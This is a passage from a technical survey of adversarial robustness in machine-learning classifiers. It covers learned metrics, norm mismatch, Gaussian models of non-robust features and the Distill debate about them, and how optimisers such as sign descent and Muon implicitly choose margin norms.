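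They compared it with plain Euclidean distance and four established metric-learning methods on six datasets, including MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Splice (DNA sequences). The four methods include neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), which maximises a smoothed count of correct nearest-neighbour decisions, and large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), which explicitly maintains a margin in the learned metric. With a single neighbour, they could compute the smallest successful ℓ2 change exactly, so the error rates below don't depend on the strength of an attack or the tightness of a bound.

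| Metric | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, radius 1 | Splice, no attack | Splice, radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.3% | 27.4% | 32.0% | 67.7% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 45.2% | 13.0% | 40.4% |
| LMNN | 3.2% | 99.9% | 19.0% | 53.3% |
| Trained for robustness | 2.4% | 22.2% | 13.0% | 37.0% |

On MNIST, the Euclidean and LMNN classifiers are almost equally accurate without an attack, but at radius 1, LMNN fails on practically every image and the Euclidean classifier on about a quarter. LMNN is trained for a large margin in the learned metric, so this is a nearly pure case of norm mismatch. On Splice, by contrast, Euclidean distance predicts class poorly, and a learned metric improves accuracy so much that it also lowers the error under attack.

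The matrix trained for robustness had the lowest error under attack on all six datasets, except for ties at the largest radii. Its lead over the Euclidean metric was small on every dataset except Splice. The linear theory suggests a small lead, because for two points the plane halfway between them in ℓ2 is already the most robust boundary against ℓ2 attacks, so a learned M can improve little unless it also finds better neighbours.

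With eleven neighbours the exact calculation is infeasible, and the size of the gap is less certain. At radius 1 on MNIST, the attack that Wang and colleagues used fooled the LMNN classifier on 33.6% of images and the Euclidean one on 10.4%. Their lower bounds could not rule out failure on 100% of images for LMNN and 36.0% for the Euclidean classifier. The true failure rates lie between these figures, but the Euclidean classifier is more robust by both measures.

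### Recursive feature machines

Recursive feature machines, introduced by Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues in 2024, learn a seminorm for a non-linear classifier. They build on kernel machines, whose output at x is a weighted sum of similarities between x and the training points. The similarity might be exp(−‖x − z‖_M/σ), where σ sets how quickly it fades with distance. An ordinary kernel machine keeps M equal to the identity matrix, which gives Euclidean distance. A recursive feature machine alternates two steps:

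1. Fit the kernel machine f with the current M.
2. Replace M by the average over the training points of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the input.

The update lengthens the directions in which the output changes quickly and shortens the others. This would do no harm if f were linear with two classes, because the gradient would be w everywhere, the new M would be wwᵀ, and a classifier retrained on the single remaining feature w·x would point along w again. With a non-linear f, the effect can build up from round to round. The gradient passes through the current M, so a direction that M has already shortened contributes a smaller gradient and tends to become shorter still, and a direction that M has sent to zero stays at zero. The ratio r between the longest and the shortest direction can therefore grow.

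Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, tested whether this learning reduces robustness. For each type of model, they chose the settings with the best accuracy on unattacked validation images, allowing up to five rounds of feature learning. They attacked the models in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with two gradient-based searches, recorded the lower of the two robust accuracies, and checked the results with a gradient-free search.

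The machines with a learned metric kept nearly all the robustness of the corresponding ordinary kernel machines. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the two were about equal. On KMNIST (Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits), the ordinary kernel machine was clearly more robust at every attack size in both norms. It was also often more robust when feature learning had improved accuracy on unattacked images. With a Laplacian kernel, the exponential similarity above, more rounds of feature learning lowered robust accuracy.

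A large gain in accuracy can outweigh a loss in distance to the decision boundary, because a model cannot be robust on images that it misclassifies without an attack. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the learned metric raised a kernel machine's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and the resulting model was the most robust of all those tested.

These experiments test the theory only indirectly, because the recursive feature machines minimised squared error rather than maximising a margin. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that their main attacks were designed for neural networks and that their datasets are fairly simple. The decline with more rounds fits the idea that the stretch compounds, but it could have other causes, such as overfitting.

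### Non-linear feature maps

A neural network can be written as f(x) = u·Φ(x) + b, where Φ is everything before the last layer. No single matrix A describes Φ, but near any given input x it behaves like one. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of slopes of every feature with respect to every input coordinate, and a small change δ moves the features by approximately J(x)δ. So J(x) takes over the role of A, and the metric

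G(x) = J(x)ᵀJ(x)

takes over the role of M. Geometers call G(x) the pullback metric, since it carries Euclidean length in feature space back to the inputs. It generally varies from one input to the next, so the same change can be short at one image and long at another. The estimated Euclidean distance to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖J(x)ᵀu‖₂.

The attacker's measure of length can be a learned one as well. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, study attacks that reword a text so that a sentiment classifier changes its verdict. One model, the proxy, judges whether the new wording still means the same, and another, the target, supplies the classifier's features. Each has its own Jacobian, P for the proxy and J for the target, with respect to coordinates that describe small rewordings. If B = PᵀP is invertible and ‖u‖₂ = 1, an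 attacker who may move the proxy's features by up to η can flip the linearised classifier exactly when

η √(uᵀJB⁻¹Jᵀu) > |f(x)|.

When B is the identity, this is the Euclidean condition η‖Jᵀu‖₂ > |f(x)|. In general, the attacker looks for directions with a large ratio of length under the target to length under the proxy. A large stretch by the target does no harm if the proxy stretches the direction equally.

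The formula is exact only for the linear approximation. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the error in the predicted change of output grows with the square of η, so the prediction is reliable for small budgets when |f(x)| is clearly above or below the threshold. Over larger distances it can be badly wrong. For example, a classifier with one input and output tanh(10x) is steep near zero and almost flat elsewhere. At x = 0.5 the output is 0.9999 and the slope is about 0.0018, so the formula puts the boundary about 550 units away, but it is actually 0.5 units away, at x = 0.

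A valid guarantee has to use the steepest slope the attacker could meet on the way. Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) prove such a guarantee in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*. For a fixed radius R, any successful ℓ2 change of length at most R must be at least as long as the feature distance divided by the largest value of ‖J(y)‖₂ over all points y within R of x, where ‖J‖₂ is the largest singular value of J. In the tanh example with R = 1, the steepest slope is 10, so the guaranteed distance is about 0.1, which is valid but only a fifth of the true distance. In the example with A = diag(1, 20), the guarantee is 2.24/20 = 0.112, close to the true 0.125.

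### Penalising the stretch

The guarantee suggests a way to train robust features before anyone knows which classifier will use them. Searching a whole ball for the steepest slope takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues penalise the sum of the squared largest singular values of the weight matrices in every layer except the last. The product of these singular values limits how much these layers can stretch a change to the input in any direction, if the activation functions have slopes of at most 1. They leave out the last layer because users of a pretrained network usually replace it.

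Shrinking the features uniformly does not help, because it reduces the feature margin and the stretch by the same factor. The penalty helps only if it reduces the largest stretch by a larger factor than it reduces the margin.

In the experiments, an attack used only the predicted class to search for the shortest successful ℓ2 change to each test image. On MNIST, with one hidden layer and 1,000 test images, the penalty increased the average distance more than a penalty on all layers did, and it reduced accuracy less. When the researchers replaced the last layer with a new one fitted to the frozen features, the distance was still larger and accuracy did not fall. On CIFAR-10, both accuracy and distance increased for an 18-layer network, mostly on images that had been close to the boundary, but the two penalties did about equally well.

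In the most informative experiment, the researchers pretrained a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. All versions reached about 96% accuracy, but their average measured distances to the decision boundary differed greatly. The best result came from using the penalty only during pretraining. Using it during adaptation usually reduced robustness. The gain was small for features learned without labels. The attack finds only upper bounds on the true distances, so part of any measured gain could come from a boundary that is harder to search.

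### When two measures of similarity disagree

Seminorms appeared early in the theory of adversarial examples. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Gao and Qi, 2017, first posted in 2016) compares a classifier with an "oracle", the process that determines the correct labels, such as a human observer. Each extracts features and then makes a simple decision, so each defines the distance between two inputs as the distance between their features. This distance is a pseudometric, the counterpart of a seminorm for distances, because two different inputs can have identical features and so lie at distance zero.

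Their main theorem assumes that the classifier's decision is constant in some region, however small, around almost every input. It gives a condition for robustness: inputs that are close for the oracle must also be close for the classifier. A single unnecessary feature can therefore ruin robustness, whatever the classifier's accuracy, because an attacker can change a feature that the oracle ignores without moving the input at all in the oracle's distance. For example, Wang and colleagues attacked two detectors of malicious PDF files and succeeded every time. The detectors relied on features, such as the presence of a long comment section, that have no bearing on whether a file is malicious.

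The theorem states that the condition is both necessary and sufficient, but the proof of necessity assumes that the classifier assigns different classes to inputs that are far apart in its features. That assumption fails if the last layer gives the extra feature no weight, so an unnecessary feature does harm only if the decision depends on it.

Another corollary, which the paper sums up as "norm doesn't matter", states that a classifier is robust if it uses the same feature space as the oracle, even when the two measure length there with different norms. This is compatible with norm mismatch, though it seems to contradict it, because the corollary doesn't say how small a change must be. In a finite-dimensional space, any two norms agree on which sequences of changes shrink to zero, so a small enough change in one is small in the other. The matrix diag(1, 20) is invertible and so meets the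 corollary's condition, yet it reduces the distance to the decision boundary by a factor of eight. An attack with a fixed radius of 0.2 succeeds against one classifier in the example and fails against the other.

For linear feature maps, the ratio that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse quantifies the earlier condition. Let A be the classifier's map and P the oracle's. Closeness under P implies closeness under A exactly when A sends to zero every direction that P sends to zero. In that case ‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ c‖Pδ‖₂ for some constant c, and the smallest such c is the greatest length under A of a change that has length 1 under P. It is 20 for A = diag(1, 20) and a Euclidean oracle. If the condition fails, c is infinite, and an attacker can change the classifier's features without changing the oracle's.

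Computing c for images would require a formula for what people regard as a small change. Most studies use an ℓp norm instead. If researchers chose the similarity measure after seeing the classifier fail, they could excuse any failure.

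## When the data's own geometry differs from the attacker's norm

A classifier may learn a non-Euclidean norm because that norm gives the fewest errors. Most data vary more in some directions than in others, and a small difference in a direction with little noise can be better evidence of class than a large difference in a noisy one.

Suppose two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, are equally common, and the inputs of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. At any input x, the log density of class +1 minus that of class −1 is 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x. The most accurate classifier, linear or not, picks the class with the higher density, so it returns the sign of w·x with w = Σ⁻¹μ. Logistic regression, a standard way to fit a linear classifier, approaches the direction of w as the training set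 grows.

The norm behind this rule is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis:

‖δ‖_Σ = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The Mahalanobis norm measures a change relative to the noise in its direction. It is the learned seminorm with M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance within each class. Its dual is √(wᵀΣw), which is the standard deviation of the output w·x within a class. By the distance formula, the class mean μ lies at Mahalanobis distance w·μ / √(wᵀΣw) from the boundary. The accuracy is Φ of this distance, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian that lies below t. The most accurate linear rule is therefore the one whose boundary is farthest from the class means in Mahalanobis distance.

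An attacker with radius ε lowers every output margin by ε‖w‖_*, where ‖·‖_* is the dual of the attack norm. The accuracy under attack is

Φ((w·μ − ε‖w‖_*) / √(wᵀΣw)).

The attack norm determines how far an attack can move the classifier's output, and the Mahalanobis distance determines how many points cross the boundary as a result.

### One precise coordinate

Let μ = (1, 0.1) and Σ = diag(1, 1/400). The first coordinate has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second coordinate predicts the class better because its class means are two standard deviations from zero instead of one, even though they are ten times closer together.

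The most accurate rule has weights Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 40). The feature map diag(1, 20) produced the same weights for the two training points ±(1, 0.1), and they match because that map makes the noise equal in both coordinates. The class means are at those same two points, so their distances from the boundary are also 2.24 in the learned norm and 0.125 in ℓ2. The rule is 98.7% accurate without an attack, but an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.125 moves the centre of each class onto the boundary and cuts accuracy to 50%.

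| Weights | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.05 | ℓ2 radius 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 40) = Σ⁻¹μ, best without an attack | 98.7% | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| (1, 20), best at radius 0.05 | 98.3% | 92.1% | 63.7% |
| (1, 1.24), best at radius 0.125 | 86.9% | 85.1% | 82.2% |
| (1, 0.1) = μ | 84.4% | 83.1% | 81.2% |

The rule w = μ puts the boundary as far as possible from the class means in ℓ2 distance, but it is not the most accurate rule at any radius in the table. It almost ignores the second coordinate, even though that coordinate still helps a little at radius 0.125. More training data would not remove the trade-off, because the table is for a designer who knows μ and Σ exactly.

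### Splitting the mean

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) works out the best accuracy any classifier can achieve against a given attacker. If the attacker can turn an example from each of two classes into the same input, any classifier gets at most one of the two right. If the attacker can pair off a share s of the two classes this way, every classifier has an error rate of at least s/2, and the paper proves that some classifier achieves this bound for the largest possible s.

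For Gaussian classes, finding the best attack comes down to splitting the mean into two parts, μ = z + y. The attacker subtracts z from every input of class +1 and adds it to every input of class −1. The attacked classes are again Gaussian, with means ±y and the same covariance, so no classifier can be more accurate than Φ(‖y‖_Σ). The attacker therefore solves

minimise ‖y‖_Σ subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε and z + y = μ.

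The theorem allows an attacker who can move freely in some directions, so Bhagoji and colleagues use seminorms for both measures of length. They show that the linear rule w = Σ⁻¹y achieves accuracy Φ(‖y‖_Σ) against every attack within the budget. Neither the attacker nor the designer can do better, so a linear classifier is optimal among all classifiers.

In the example with ℓ2 radius 0.125, the best split is z ≈ (0.079, 0.097) and y ≈ (0.921, 0.003). The attacker puts most of the perturbation into the second coordinate and removes 97% of its mean, because a unit of ℓ2 length along that coordinate removes twenty times as much Mahalanobis distance as it does along the first.

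If the attacker also measures changes by the Mahalanobis distance, favouring one coordinate gains nothing. The best split is then z = εμ/‖μ‖_Σ, which leaves a y that still points along μ. (The paper prints this solution without the division by ‖μ‖_Σ.) The optimal weights are therefore Σ⁻¹μ for every budget up to ‖μ‖_Σ, where the two attacked classes coincide. The attack still lowers accuracy from Φ(‖μ‖_Σ) to Φ(‖μ‖_Σ − ε), but a designer who knows μ and Σ can choose the classifier without knowing the attacker's budget.

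When the norms differ, y generally changes direction as the budget grows, so the best classifier depends on the budget and gives up some accuracy on unattacked inputs. If the attacker is bounded in ℓ∞, Σ is the identity matrix and every μᵢ is positive, the attacker sets zᵢ = min(μᵢ, ε), and the best classifier's weights are μᵢ − min(μᵢ, ε). Coordinates with means of at most ε get zero weight, however many there are.

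The earlier example of one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones can be modelled as a Gaussian with mean μ = (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) and unit noise in every coordinate. The most accurate rule without an attack uses all 101 coordinates and scores 92.1%, but its accuracy falls to 73.8% under ℓ∞ changes of 0.1. The optimal rule at that radius uses only the strong coordinate, and scores 84.1% without an attack and 81.6% with one. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the weak coordinates are useful, and that they are non-robust only because of the constraint people have placed on the attacker.

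### What robust training does to the learned covariance

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion in the same year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They also study two Gaussian classes, but their learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the training data most probable. The attacker changes each input to make it as improbable as possible under the fitted model.

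Their first theorem gives the attacker a price C for each unit of squared ℓ2 length, instead of a fixed radius. If the learner has fitted the true covariance, a direction with variance σ adds

(Cσ / (Cσ − 1))² − 1

to the loss, up to a constant factor. The price must be above 1/σ for every direction, or the attacker would move inputs without limit. With C = 500, the variances 1 and 1/400 of the example add 0.004 and 24. If the same total variance were spread equally over both coordinates, the two together would add 0.016. The theorem states that, for a fixed total variance, the added loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the Mahalanobis distance is a multiple of ℓ2 length. In this sense vulnerability is a misalignment between the two metrics.

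However, this formula leaves out the class means. A low-variance direction in which both classes have the same mean adds just as much loss, even though the best classifier gives it no weight and an attack along it changes no decisions. The formula measures how far apart the two metrics are, not how many errors an attacker can cause.

In the second theorem the learner trains against the attacks. It still estimates the true mean, but each variance σ becomes

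σ/2 + 1/λ + √(σ/λ + σ²/4),

where λ falls as the attacks get larger. In the example, λ = 200 corresponds to attacks of a typical length of 0.05. The smaller variance then quadruples, from 0.0025 to 0.01, and the larger one grows by only 1%. The weights change from (1, 40) to about (1, 10), so robust training has moved the learned metric towards ℓ2. A third theorem concerns the angle between w and μ, which determines the ℓ2 distance from the class mean to the boundary. In the worst case over all means, the cosine of this angle rises, here from about 0.10 to 0.20.

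The new rule scores 96.4% without an attack and 74.6% at ℓ2 radius 0.125, where the original rule scored 50%. At radius 0.05 it scores 91.0%, no better than the original rule, while the best rule scores 92.1%. Training against an attacker who makes inputs improbable differs from training against one who flips decisions, so the theorem gives the direction of the change but not the best amount. The theorem's proof also covers only small budgets and an attacker whose changes have a fixed average length. As the number of dimensions grows, this becomes equivalent to a fixed length for every input.

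### Training on wrongly labelled images

Ilyas and colleagues argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the class but change easily under an attack. They define a feature as any function from inputs to numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after the worst change the attacker can make. Whether a feature is robustly useful therefore depends on the attack's norm and radius.

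*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that an attack of radius ε lowers the correlation between a linear feature a·x and the label by ε times the dual norm of a, divided by the standard deviation of a·x over the whole dataset. In the paper's two-coordinate example, the second coordinate is the more useful feature, with a correlation of 0.89 compared with 0.71 for the first, but it is not robust. An ℓ2 attack of radius 0.125 lowers its correlation to −0.22 and the first coordinate's to 0.62.

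The main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such features. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary 50-layer network on CIFAR-10. They then altered each training image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2, until the network assigned it to a chosen other class, and relabelled the image with that class. They chose the class at random for one dataset and always used the next class in the list for the other, so every cat image in the second was labelled "deer". Nearly all the labels in both datasets look wrong to a person.

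The researchers then trained new networks in the ordinary way on the altered images and tested them on the original test images with their correct labels. The networks scored 63.3% after training with random target classes and 43.7% with the next-class rule. Random guessing would score 10%. Under the next-class rule, a network that recognised cats by their visible shape would have called the test cats "deer", but only 16.2% of the predictions matched the shifted labels. When the researchers instead used an adversarially trained network to make the altered images, 5.8% of the predictions matched the correct labels and 65.5% matched the shifted ones.

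Another experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. The researchers started from a randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels until its last-layer features in an adversarially trained network matched those of a training image. They gave the adjusted image the training image's label, then trained a new network on images made this way, without any attacks. As a control, they did the same with the features of an ordinary network.

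| Training images and method | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.25 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Images rebuilt from robust features, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Images rebuilt from ordinary features, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images made ordinary training produce a network with some robustness, though much less than adversarial training gave.

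### The replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no replication attempt failed. The disagreements were mostly about interpretation.

One concern was that an attack might also slightly strengthen robust features, which the new network could then learn from. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten provably robust features. With random target classes, it scored 23.5% on the original test images, so robust features explain part of that result. With the next-class rule, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance. The network's 43.7% under the next-class rule is therefore stronger evidence for useful non-robust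 features, even though it is lower than the random-class result.

Eric Wallace found that a classifier trained on another model's mistakes, or on that model's predictions for images from an unrelated dataset, also works on the true test set. So learning from wrongly labelled data does not require adversarial changes. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, reply that in all these cases the new model picks up features from the old one, and that this could not work if those features were useless on real images.

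*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes attacks that fooled one network while ten others, trained from different random starting points, classified the image correctly. With ℓ∞ radius 8/255, 98.6% of these attacks fooled the target network but only 0.8% fooled a newly trained one, compared with 52.1% for ordinary attacks. A network trained on these adversarial examples, each labelled as the next class, scored 2.5% on the correct labels, so the examples contain nothing that helps to classify real images.

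Nakkiran also constructed data in which the geometry gives no reason for fragility. Each image is all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear rule tells the two apart under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.9. A network trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility came from fitting label noise, so we can't conclude from a network's fragility alone that the data's norm differs from the attacker's.

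Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They explain that they meant to claim that fixing the bugs would leave the useful non-robust features in place, not that adversarial examples cannot be bugs or that the dataset is their only cause.

To see how much each explanation covers, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, checked whether an attack on one network also changed the average output of four others trained the same way. If it did not, they counted the example as a bug. On ordinary networks, a sizable share of successful attacks with small ℓ∞ radii were bugs, while larger attacks mostly changed shared features. Adversarial training protected against both, and only attacks of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 reliably changed the shared features of adversarially trained networks.

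Crawford and colleagues also repeated the experiment with images rebuilt from robust features, and found that these images still contained non-robust features. The network trained on them was only 2.0% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. This test is much harder than the original one, because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the largest radius that Ilyas and colleagues used.

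*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of whether non-robust features help methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The researchers built images that contained only robust or only non-robust features, trained networks on them with four methods, and fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original images. For the worst method on CIFAR-10, the ratio was 0.79 with robust features and 0.31 with non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

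The Gaussian example suggests another interpretation. Its second coordinate is the best predictor of class but accounts for only 0.6% of the total variance, so representing it would barely reduce the error of a method that learns by reconstructing its inputs. A feature can therefore be of little use in learning without labels and still predict them.

### From Gaussians to images

The Gaussian model is proof that an accurate classifier can be fragile without overfitting, a shortage of data or a flawed training method. But its trade-off between accuracy and robustness also depends on the overlap between its two classes, and classes of images may not overlap in the same way. Ilyas and colleagues sketch a separable dataset in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile boundary, while robust training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In that dataset, the mismatch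 reduces the distance to the boundary, but choosing a better boundary restores it with no loss of accuracy.

Bhagoji and colleagues tested for overlap between classes with their pairing argument, using 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two images from different classes count as a pair if they are at most 2ε apart, since the attacker can then move both to a point between them. For ℓ∞ attacks, the smallest possible error rate was almost always zero until ε reached 0.5, where the attacker can make any two images identical. That is about sixteen times the usual radius of 8/255. For ℓ2 attacks, adversarially trained networks made more errors than this minimum, and the gap grew with the radius. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training stopped converging beyond an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, although it would take a much larger radius to force every classifier down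 to chance.

So at the usual ℓ∞ radius, these samples don't force a classifier to give up accuracy for robustness, whereas the Gaussian model would. The calculation covers only the sampled images, though. A larger sample would contain closer pairs, and even if a classifier is accurate and robust on every sampled image, training may be unable to find it or it may fail on new images.

It is also unclear what a non-robust feature of an image looks like. *Distill*'s commenters and later researchers have suggested several candidates. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of features that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless patterns in the dataset. An attacker could change such a part without changing the whole animal.

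For linear features, Goh computed the principal components of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs, then measured how useful each one was and how robust it was to ℓ2 attacks. The less robust components were also less useful, and none was both fragile and highly predictive, unlike the second coordinate in the Gaussian example. Goh obtained useful non-robust features only by combining components. One way was to add up many fragile, individually weak components, which resembles the hundred weak coordinates more than the single precise one. The other was to mix one robust, useful component with one fragile, useless one. This second method exposes a flaw in the definition, because a feature can count as useful and non-robust even when the part that predicts the class is robust and the part that an attacker exploits predicts nothing.

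## How the optimiser and the architecture select a norm

If one flat boundary separates the training data, infinitely many do, and an ordinary loss function contains no norm for choosing between them. The training algorithm still selects one, and its tendency to select certain boundaries over others is called its implicit bias. For linear classifiers, this bias often amounts to maximising the margin in some norm, even if nobody chose that norm deliberately.

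### Steepest descent

Steepest descent fixes a norm on the weights and repeatedly takes the step that lowers the loss most for its length in that norm. Each norm produces a different algorithm:

- ℓ2 gives gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss in that weight.
- ℓ∞ gives sign gradient descent, which changes every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of each slope.
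- ℓ1 gives coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

Suriya Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for separable data and the exponential loss, each version maximises the margin per unit of its own weight norm. The exponential loss is the average of exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ) over the training points. If ‖·‖ is the norm that measures the steps, then minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖ approaches its largest possible value, γ, from any starting weights, provided the steps are small enough.

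Suppose the steps are tiny and the weights w start at zero. Let u be weights of length 1 whose smallest output margin is γ. A step along u raises every output margin by at least γ per unit of length, so it lowers the loss L at a rate of at least γL, and the steepest step does at least as well. After steps of total length S, the loss is at most exp(−γS). With n training points, no single term can exceed n times the average, so every output margin is at least γS − log n. The length of w is at most S, so the ratio of the smallest output margin to the length of w is at least γ − (log n)/S. As the loss approaches zero, S grows without limit and the ratio approaches γ.

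The denominator is the weight norm, so by the distance formula the ratio is a distance in the dual norm. Faghri and colleagues combine this with the equivalence theorem to find which attack each optimiser resists best. The last two columns of the table apply the result to the earlier example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones.

| Optimiser | Weight norm | Most robust against | Weights in the example | ℓ∞ distance in the example |
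|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ℓ2 | ℓ2 attacks | (1, 0.1, …, 0.1) | 0.182 |
| Sign gradient descent | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 attacks | (1, 1, …, 1) | 0.109 |
| Coordinate descent | ℓ1 | ℓ∞ attacks | (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 |

In this example, each method moves in its final direction from the first step, because the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 0.1, …, 0.1). All three drive the loss to zero, but their ℓ∞ distances differ by up to a factor of nine.

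On most data, gradient descent approaches its final direction slowly. With a fixed step size, its weights grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the term (log n)/S shrinks very slowly. The theorem leaves out the constant b. Adding a coordinate that always equals 1 makes b an ordinary weight, but the norm then includes b, so the result can differ from the true maximum-margin plane.

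Faghri and colleagues ran gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign gradient descent for 10,000 steps on synthetic Gaussian data and searched for the largest attack radius that caused no training errors. Coordinate descent found a maximally robust classifier against ℓ∞ attacks, and sign gradient descent found one against ℓ1 attacks. One sentence in the paper also attributes ℓ2 robustness to coordinate descent, but this is almost certainly a slip for gradient descent, because their corollary links ℓ2 to gradient descent and the plot's caption pairs each attack with one optimiser. Coordinate descent fell slightly short of the exact solution from a convex solver, which they attributed to its slower convergence.

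### Mini-batches

The theorem assumes that every step uses the gradient over the whole training set, but in practice training uses mini-batches, which are small random samples of the data. Nacson and colleagues showed in 2019 that mini-batch gradient descent still approaches the ℓ2 maximum margin if the steps are small enough. For other optimisers, the theorem's conclusion can fail completely when training uses mini-batches.

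Li, Tang and Zou (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*, give an example with two training points, (1, −0.1) in one class and (0.1, −1) in the other. Sign gradient descent on the full data separates them at the first step, with weights proportional to (1, 1). Both points have the sign pattern (1, −1), so if the method sees one point at a time, each step adds or subtracts a multiple of (1, −1). The resulting weights c(1, −1) give both points the output 1.1c, and hence the same class, whatever the step sizes or order.

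Momentum, which averages recent gradients, restores an approximate version of the result. If an epoch (one pass through the data) contains m batches, β is the share of the old average that each step keeps, and R is the largest ℓ1 length of an input, the guaranteed margin is

γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R.

This bound is very pessimistic. For ten batches, it is positive only if β exceeds about 0.999, but in an experiment with 200 points in batches of 20, Li and colleagues reached the ℓ2 maximum margin with β = 0.99. They moved partway towards it with β = 0.5 and failed to reach it without momentum. They also prove that variance reduction, which corrects each batch's gradient with a full gradient computed once per epoch, recovers the exact full-batch margin for any batch size, though their bound on its speed is worse.

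With one example per step and no momentum, sign gradient descent may not converge to a maximum-margin classifier. Li and colleagues analyse data in which every input lies along its own class's axis, at varying distances from the origin. On these data, the weights it converges to depend on how many examples each class has, but not on those distances. A maximum-margin classifier depends on the points closest to the boundary, however many others there are.

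### Muon

Muon, an optimiser that has attracted attention for training large language models, updates whole weight matrices. If the gradient is G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, idealised Muon steps along −UVᵀ, which sets all the non-zero singular values to 1. This is steepest descent in the spectral norm, the largest singular value of a matrix. If the inputs are matrices and the output is the sum of the products of matching entries of the weights and the input, the dual norm is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. So idealised Muon should find the linear classifier that is most robust to attacks measured in the nuclear norm.

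The software approximates UVᵀ. It divides G by its Frobenius norm (the ℓ2 length of all its entries) plus 10⁻⁷, a constant that prevents division by zero, and then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that on separable data this version converges to the Frobenius maximum margin, as gradient descent does. As the loss approaches zero, the gradient eventually becomes much smaller than the constant, so the division no longer normalises it. The polynomial is almost linear near zero, so it multiplies all the tiny singular values by about the same factor, and the update becomes an ordinary gradient step.

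The training matrix diag(2, 1) illustrates the two biases. The Frobenius solution has weights proportional to diag(2, 1), and the spectral solution has weights proportional to diag(1, 1). The matrix's distance from the Frobenius solution's boundary is 2.24 in the Frobenius norm and 2.5 in the nuclear norm. Its distance from the spectral solution's boundary is 2.12 in the Frobenius norm and 3 in the nuclear norm. Removing the constant does not restore the spectral solution. With a simpler cubic polynomial and no constant, one application gives weights in the ratio 1.57 to 1 and two give 1.22 to 1, so neither the Frobenius nor the spectral margin is maximal. Wu and colleagues show that Muon can recover the spectral margin if the number of applications grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

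The theorem describes a limit that real training may never approach. Five applications of the standard polynomial multiply a tiny singular value by about 485, so the update becomes linear only when the gradient's length is well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For the logistic loss and inputs of length 1, the theorem's sufficient condition also requires a step size below one billionth. At ordinary gradient and step sizes, Muon's updates are much closer to the spectral ones, but the theorem doesn't determine which margin a run of practical length favours.

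### Adaptive methods and the wrong dual norm

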